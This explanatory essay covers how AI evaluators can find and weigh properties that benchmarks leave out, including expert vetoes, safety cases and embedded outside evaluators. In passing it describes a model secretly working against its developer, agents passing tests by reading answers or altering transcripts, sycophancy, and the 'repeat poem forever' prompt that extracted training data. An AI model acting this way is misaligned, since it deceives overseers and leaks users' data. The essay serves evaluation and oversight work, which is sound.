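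The interviews also show why open questions are useful. The researchers wanted to discuss how the meaning of a concept such as safety changes over time, but the participants kept returning to problems they found more urgent, including leaked test questions and benchmarks on which every model scores well. A questionnaire limited to the original subject would have missed these problems.

Users may have different concerns from developers. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 study that compared the available medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI tools for. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet the clinicians' needs, and none covered the tasks they requested most urgently.

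Asking people about a particular case usually works better than asking about their general satisfaction. A school that asks pupils whether they like the tutor may hear mostly approval, as OpenAI did from its thumbs-up button. If it asks them to describe the last time they got stuck, it may learn that they copied the solution. But people can report only what they have noticed and are willing to admit, and the people a system harms most may be the hardest to reach. Evaluators also have to turn a vague feeling, like the unease of GPT-4o's testers, into something more specific before they can test for it.

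### Hard to measure, untried or vague

How an evaluator should respond to an omission depends on the reason for it. Perhaps nobody has tried to measure the property, or it is difficult to measure, or people disagree about what it is.

A property is probably untried rather than hard to measure if informed people agree on what would count as evidence and someone could obtain that evidence at a reasonable cost. Sycophancy was one such property when OpenAI launched its April 2025 update, because a test for it had existed since 2022. The electricity used to train a model is another, since the developer or its data-centre provider presumably paid for it.

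If people agree on what evidence they need but can't get it quickly or safely, the property is hard to measure. For example, whether a model enables novices to do dangerous laboratory work is a fairly clear question, but answering it takes a long and expensive uplift trial. An evaluator can look for a cheaper partial measure, as long as the original property stays on the list.

To find out whether a property is too vague, an evaluator can ask two qualified people to judge the same cases separately. Suppose two teachers watch 20 recordings and decide whether each pupil is working independently. They agree on 12. If each says yes half the time, they would agree on 10 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

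$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.2$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The teachers then discover that one counts looking at a worked example as independent work and the other doesn't. They settle on the definition "starts the problem within two minutes without asking for help" and agree on 18 of 20 new recordings, which gives a kappa of 0.8 if their answers are still evenly split. The new definition gives the school something it can measure, but it is narrower than independence, since a pupil can start quickly and make no progress.

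Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer who was building a mental health benchmark and found that clinicians disagreed about what counted as harm, so he organised group training and several rounds of labelling. Another developer they interviewed thought that disagreement about safety was often worth keeping because stereotypes, for example, differ around the world. If raters agree within each country but disagree between countries, the property may be clear enough within each country, and the evaluator should report separate scores.

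Evaluators can also make a property look clearer than it is. Li and colleagues cite a review of safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues, which found that 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels and that designers often dealt with it by excluding borderline cases. This improves agreement but removes the cases where a model most needs good judgement.

### Who decides what to measure

Some properties may go unmeasured because the people who could pay for a test have little to gain from the result. Branford and Kraft make this argument about AI benchmarks in general. High scores bring prestige, citations and investment, so researchers focus on work that raises their scores on the leading benchmarks. Those benchmarks come mostly from well-funded Western institutions, and only a few companies can afford to compete for the top scores. Work that doesn't raise a score, such as improving models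 in less widely used languages, attracts less attention and money. The companies that benefit then have even more influence over what counts as progress.

Branford and Kraft borrow the idea of *structural injustice* from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in which ordinary, defensible choices can together put some groups at a systematic disadvantage, even if nobody intends it. A researcher who uses a popular benchmark to make her results comparable does nothing wrong, but she makes the benchmark slightly harder for others to avoid. Branford and Kraft consider the injustice avoidable because the largest companies could change the system.

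Eriksson and colleagues likewise report that many benchmarks originated in industry and concentrate on tasks with high potential economic rewards. The most direct evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues' interviews, in which developers said they gave low priority to disclosing matters such as costs and moderators' labour unless disclosure helped people adopt the product or a rule required it. Technical difficulty does not easily explain this, since companies already have much of the information.

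Commercial interest doesn't explain every gap. Exam questions are easy to score, and that alone may explain why the six benchmarks contain so many questions about facts. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish results on biological and cyber risks, even though a worrying result can force them to restrict a product. And commercial interest sometimes favours a property that users care about, such as not inventing facts.

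Any evaluation has to select what it measures. The school can't test everything about a tutor, and the EU's list of risks reflects its writers' priorities as much as a company's list does. Branford and Kraft accept that benchmarking is inevitably reductive and that science needs some shared standards. They object to a narrow group making the selection and presenting the result as neutral. They want more people to help choose what to measure, and they want evaluators to make more limited claims about particular uses.

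Wider participation would probably produce a better but longer list of properties, and someone would still have to decide which tests to pay for. Evaluators could make a modest improvement by publishing who chose the properties, who funded the tests and what they considered but left out. Readers could then tell whether a company skipped a test because it was impossible or because the company expected an unwelcome result.

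### Omissions that nobody can name

All five procedures work only if someone can name what is missing. Whoever writes a definition has to think of each part, and a map has rows only for the properties its makers listed. A teacher who rereads a disputed reply has to recognise what is wrong with it. Incidents and interviews bring in more people, but one of them still has to notice the problem and describe it.

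In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output several megabytes of its training data, some of it sensitive. Eriksson and colleagues use this case to show how a weakness can stay hidden in a model that appears safe. Evaluators already knew that models could leak private data, so a coverage map might well have had a row for privacy, perhaps even with a test in it. But hardly anyone would have thought to try that prompt, so the test would have been falsely reassuring.

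Evaluators can sometimes estimate how much they are still missing from a particular source. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next observation is of a new kind roughly equals the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. Suppose the school sorts 200 complaints about the tutor by type, and 10 are the only complaint of their type. The chance that the next complaint will be of a new type is then about 10 in 200, or 5%. If the number were 60 in 200, the school should keep collecting complaints before deciding what to test. But the estimate covers only problems that lead to complaints, so a low figure would not be evidence that pupils can work alone.

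## How to keep unmeasured properties in the decision

Once an evaluator has found a property that the scores leave out, someone still has to weigh it against those scores. Giving experienced people more say may not improve the decision, because decades of psychological research suggests that they often predict worse than a simple formula does.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as how well students would do at college or whether a prisoner would reoffend. Each study compared trained people, who judged the evidence themselves, with a formula that combined it in a fixed way. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the people or better.

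*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. More experience didn't close the gap. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is a reason to be cautious about trusting a tester's impression after a long conversation with a model.

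Political experts have a similar record. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts. On average, the experts barely beat random guessing and did worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue.

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. An expert may give the same evidence more weight on Monday than on Friday, while a formula always gives it the same weight.

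Researchers can compare a person with a formula only if they have an outcome to count, such as students' grades. Suppose a college wants curious students. A formula might predict grades better than the admissions tutor does but select less curious people. Researchers who recorded only grades would then conclude that the formula did better.

### Experts rate, a rule combines

Hillel Einhorn, in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972), separated two jobs that experts usually do together, rating the features of a case and combining those ratings into an overall judgment. Doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated several features of each sample and then its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the features did predict survival,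 so the doctors had seen the relevant information but combined it badly.

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that a very crude formula will often beat the experts. The formula puts sensibly chosen variables on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. This is useful when there is too little data to estimate the best weights.

Standardizing the scores and weighting them equally would also have helped the school's purchasing committee, which didn't know how much a teacher's memo should count against a three-point lead in accuracy. Equal weights are arbitrary, but the committee's weight of nearly zero for the memo was arbitrary too. Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy across tutors is three points, so tutor A leads by one standard deviation. The teacher rates how well each tutor prepares pupils to work alone and gives A a 2 and B a 4, on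 a scale where the standard deviation is one point. B then leads by two standard deviations on that rating, and by one overall when the two scores count equally.

Averaging ratings works poorly when one fault is enough to ruin a product. A model rated 5 on five properties and 1 on a sixth averages 4.33, which beats a model rated 4 on everything, even if the 1 is for encouraging people to stop taking their medication. A developer could set minimum ratings, but it would have to know in advance which properties need them.

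Warning signs are even harder to weigh when the events are rare. A company that has released 40 updates, two of them with serious faults, can't estimate from that record how much weight to give each of six warning signs. The experts have the same problem, since they have seen only two failures and may have learned the wrong lesson from both. Marshall had a similar shortage of outcomes in his net assessment work, because the wars he cared about most had not happened. This shortage is a reason to distrust a fitted formula, but it doesn't make intuition more reliable.

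### A right to block a launch

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema most Fridays. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury is too rare for the formula to include and its effect is obvious. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people who may overrule a formula whenever they like tend to find too many exceptions.

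This suggests a veto with two levels. A tester who can describe a serious fault and show examples of it should be able to block a launch. A tester who only feels that something is wrong, as some GPT-4o testers did, should be able to delay the launch long enough to find out what it is.

The main cost is delay. If $p$ is the chance that the tester has noticed a real fault, $H$ the harm that a pause would prevent and $D$ the cost of pausing, the pause is worthwhile when

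$$pH > D$$

If a real fault would do 20 times as much harm as the delay, a 5% chance of one is enough to justify a pause. Most pauses would then turn out to be unnecessary, and managers who judge the veto by how many pauses reveal a fault will be tempted to abolish it.

A veto is also weak if the people who want to launch can overrule it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. A company could reasonably give its leaders the final decision, but they should at least have to put their reasons in writing.

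There is little direct evidence of how well such vetoes work, because companies rarely disclose the launches they stopped. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches on qualitative grounds. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has held back GPT-6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards, and that its stricter requirements slow down releases. The paper doesn't say whether a tester's judgement has ever been the deciding reason for holding back a release.

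### Ratings, transcripts and field trials

A vague impression becomes better evidence if testers form it without knowing what they are supposed to find. A developer could show 12 testers paired conversations with the old and new models in random order and ask which model seems wrong. If the models didn't differ, 10 or more testers would pick the new one only about 2% of the time. The testers don't have to explain their choice, so the method works even for a fault nobody has named.

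More detailed ratings are useful once someone has a list of properties. Each tester should rate them separately, before seeing the benchmark scores or talking to the others, because the loudest person in a meeting can otherwise turn five opinions into one. Averaging also removes some of the noise. If two testers' ratings have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two panels of $n$ testers should have a correlation of

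$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, panels of five would reach 0.68 only if the testers' errors were independent. Five engineers who all like flattery would agree with one another and miss the problem.

Such ratings also need a baseline, like the human-written changes that METR mixed in with the AI-written code, so that nobody mistakes the raters' general strictness for a fault in the model. The main constraint is the raters' time, and a company with weekly updates may be able to use a full panel only for the larger ones.

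Reading transcripts takes less work and can reveal how a model got its score. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random ones is $1-(1-p)^n$. Someone who reads 200 has a 98% chance of seeing a fault that affects 2% of them, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 0.1%. Reading 200 transcripts at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. Readers should also take a separate sample from the highest-scoring runs, because an agent that passed by reading the answers would probably be among them. The method works only if readers recognise the fault and the agent couldn't alter the transcripts.

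Field trials can show what happens over weeks of real use, as uplift trials do for laboratory work. OpenAI's plan to let volunteers try some models before release is a modest version of this. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most users, and the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot may not volunteer or may enjoy the flattery. A trial also exposes real people to the model's flaws, so it should come after the other checks.

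### Lists of omissions and safety cases

The easiest remedy is a written list of the properties nobody measured. Someone who reads "effect on lonely users: not tested" before deciding on a launch may still approve it, but can't later claim that the tests covered everything. Connable's contextual assessment was similarly meant to keep doubts attached to the figures that people sent to headquarters.

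In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks a severe risk only if the risk is "measurable", among other criteria. This is practical, because a threshold means little if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI also kept a second list of risks that did not yet meet its criteria, including long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. Listing these risks is much better than forgetting them, but OpenAI attached its binding thresholds to the tracked risks. Each item on a list of omissions needs an owner and a date, or the list may grow with every release.

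A *safety case* goes further. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such arguments come from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer starts with the conclusion it wants to draw, breaks it into the claims that would have to be true, and gives evidence for each, so readers can see which claims lack evidence.

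Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is using a similar structure to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
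4. If a model reasoned about it, someone could detect that reasoning.

Setting the claims out like this shows how they depend on one another, which a single score for "alignment" would hide. If the fourth is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence for the third, because staff might not have noticed an attempt. Even if each of four claims has a 90% chance of being true and the chances are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

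Safety cases take a lot of expert time, and the developer that wants to launch usually writes the argument. It may leave out an inconvenient claim without leaving a visible gap. Outside review helps. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automated AI research, and its updated review anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Reviewers can't easily do this with a benchmark score, because it contains no reasoning to correct.

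In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers arguing that an aircraft is safe can draw on decades of failures, but each new AI model may behave in ways that the last one didn't. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

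### Making scores safer to use

Evaluators will go on using scores, so it also helps to make them harder to exploit. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, describes several ways to do this. For a school that pays its tutor supplier by results, they would work roughly as follows:

| Strategy | In the school | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The supplier doesn't know what the test contains | Suppliers gradually work it out |
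| Randomisation | The school draws lots to decide what it will score | Seems unfair and weakens motivation |
| Diversification | The school scores hints and unaided work as well as accuracy | More to administer, and each measure can be gamed |
| Specification after the fact | The school chooses the weights once the work is done | The school can favour a supplier it already prefers |

Randomisation can also save money. In the simplified multitask model, with the tasks as substitutes and a reward of 2 for accuracy alone, the supplier did 2 units of work on accuracy and none on hints. Suppose the school instead draws lots after the work is finished, with a three-in-four chance of paying 2 per unit of accuracy and a one-in-four chance of paying 2 per unit of work on hints. A supplier that doesn't mind the risk would then do 1 unit of each. The school gets both but pays for an expensive review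 of the hints only a quarter of the time.

Diversifying the measures doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim gives the example of adding tests in more subjects when pupils are cheating on tests. To limit the unfairness of specifying measures after the fact, he suggests fixing the list in advance and changing only the weights, or letting an uninvolved third party choose.

These strategies assume that the evaluator and the people under evaluation are separate. A developer that tests its own model can't keep the questions secret from itself, but it can keep them from the team that trains the model. It can also keep some measurements out of training. Manheim distinguishes measuring something to learn about it from rewarding people for the result, which creates the pressure to game it. OpenAI's September guidelines apply this idea by recommending that developers hide a model's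 step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring.

Manheim also suggests no longer maximising the score. If the school treats 90% accuracy as a pass, tutors A and B both pass, and the committee can choose between them on other grounds. The supplier also gains nothing from raising its score from 94% to 96%. However, a fixed standard gives nobody a reason to do better than a pass. A limit can also become a target, and Manheim cites a concern that airlines began scheduling crews close to the legal maximum once they had to record working hours.

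### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but worth fixing, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026). He accepts most of the criticism, but points out that the field made enormous progress by competing on benchmarks.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that benchmarks rank models well even when their scores mean little. For about a decade, researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't carry over to other sets of images, but the order of the models mostly did. When researchers built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, and trained the main models from that period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same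 order.

A score is much more useful for choosing between two candidate models, which requires only a ranking, than for deciding whether a model is safe enough. For that decision, a developer needs to know how often the model will do harm, and the score can't supply that absolute figure.

Hardt also explains why language models have made rankings less reliable. Each model has trained on different data, so a worse model's training may have prepared it better for the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. That seems a good way to compare underlying ability, but it wouldn't suit a safety test, because extra training in refusing harmful requests would change the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe.

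When a ranking combines many tasks, adding a weak model can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, so A has the better average rank. Now add a weak model, C, that comes last on those three tasks but beats A on the other two, where B comes first. A's average rank goes from 1.4 to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. Reporting the tasks separately avoids the problem, but then someone has to decide which ones matter.

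Using AI models as judges won't remove the need for people. These models tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a small number of human labels, but Hardt says that when the new model being judged is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

### Evaluators inside the company

Better tests may not help if the people running them need a good result. Gasser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology) that AI measurements are made inside the system they are meant to evaluate, under the same commercial pressures as the models. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions only while a test was running.

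Gasser and colleagues overstate their argument when they say that a model adapts to an evaluation while taking it. A test normally changes a model only if the developer trains on it or something similar, or uses the scores to choose between versions. But developers do all of these things, so the broader point holds. Gasser and colleagues recommend several evaluators with different incentives, regular independent reviews, and sunset clauses that invalidate a benchmark unless someone confirms that it still works. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it.

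Outside evaluators used to see mainly the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent evaluation.

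Anthropic has gone further so far. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. The terms for METR at Anthropic, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Infobae describe them, differ from Apollo's at OpenAI:

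| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Freely with approved staff only |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
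| Using what staff say | No special rule reported | OpenAI must confirm it, or Apollo must establish it independently |

The limits on talking to staff matter most for unmeasured properties, because an engineer can mention a worry that nobody has recorded in a log. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, making this point. She adds that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, where staff reportedly discussed ChatGPT's sycophancy in 2025. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

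An evaluator's independence also depends on its finances. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. Accenture is too large to need this contract, but it might not want to upset a partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

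An independent evaluator can still get a misleading result from a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative beyond the settings of the test. The companies also don't have to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings carry little weight in decisions. Both schemes were only weeks old in November 2026, so it was too early to tell whether their findings would affect decisions.

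### A launch decision with a veto

Suppose the tutor's supplier wants to release an update. It has a written rule that combines minimum scores, blinded ratings from eight teachers and a veto:

| Check | Old version | New version | Needed for launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 500 questions | 94% | 96% | At least 92% |
| Clear explanations (1–5) | 4.2 | 4.4 | Drop of 0.3 at most |
| Lets the pupil try first (1–5) | 3.9 | 3.7 | Drop of 0.3 at most |
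| Pupils' thumbs-up rate | 71% | 78% | No minimum |
| Pupils' unaided work | Not measured | Not measured | Listed as a gap |

The update passes every check, but two of the teachers object, with transcripts, because the new version gives away the solution as soon as a pupil sounds upset. Few pupils in the sample sounded upset, so the average rating hardly moved. Under the rule, two objections pause the launch for five days. During that time, other staff read 100 random conversations with upset pupils from each version, without knowing which version is which. The launch stays blocked if the fault is at least twice as common in the new version as in the old one.

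They find it in 12 of the old conversations and 41 of the new ones. The difference is far too large to be luck, so the supplier has to fix the fault. The supplier also has a likely explanation for the higher thumbs-up rate. If the counts had been 12 and 14, the supplier would have launched five days late.

A manager who wanted to launch anyway could get round this rule in several ways. The most direct is to override it, which the rule presumably allows in an emergency. If the manager overrides nine objections out of ten, the teachers are only advisers, so the supplier should publish the number of overrides. The manager could also split the update into four releases, each of which lowers the "try first" rating by 0.2. All four would pass, and together they would take the rating from 3.9 to 3.1. Comparing each release with a fixed older version would prevent this. The manager could also choose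 teachers who rarely object, or give them an afternoon to read what should take a week.

Teachers can abuse the veto too. A teacher who dislikes AI tutors could object to every release, and anyone can find three bad replies given enough transcripts. The main protection is to have other people count how often the fault appears in a random sample of conversations, because the objector doesn't choose the sample.

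If the supplier judged teachers by the share of their objections that the count confirms, the teachers would stop reporting anything they weren't sure of, including the vague unease that the veto was meant to catch. The supplier would do better to check the rule as a whole, by recording each objection and looking at what happened after the launches that went ahead. This doesn't cover blocked launches, because a version that nobody used produces no complaints. The supplier could learn something about those by offering a few of them to informed volunteers, provided the suspected fault is mild enough to make that acceptable.
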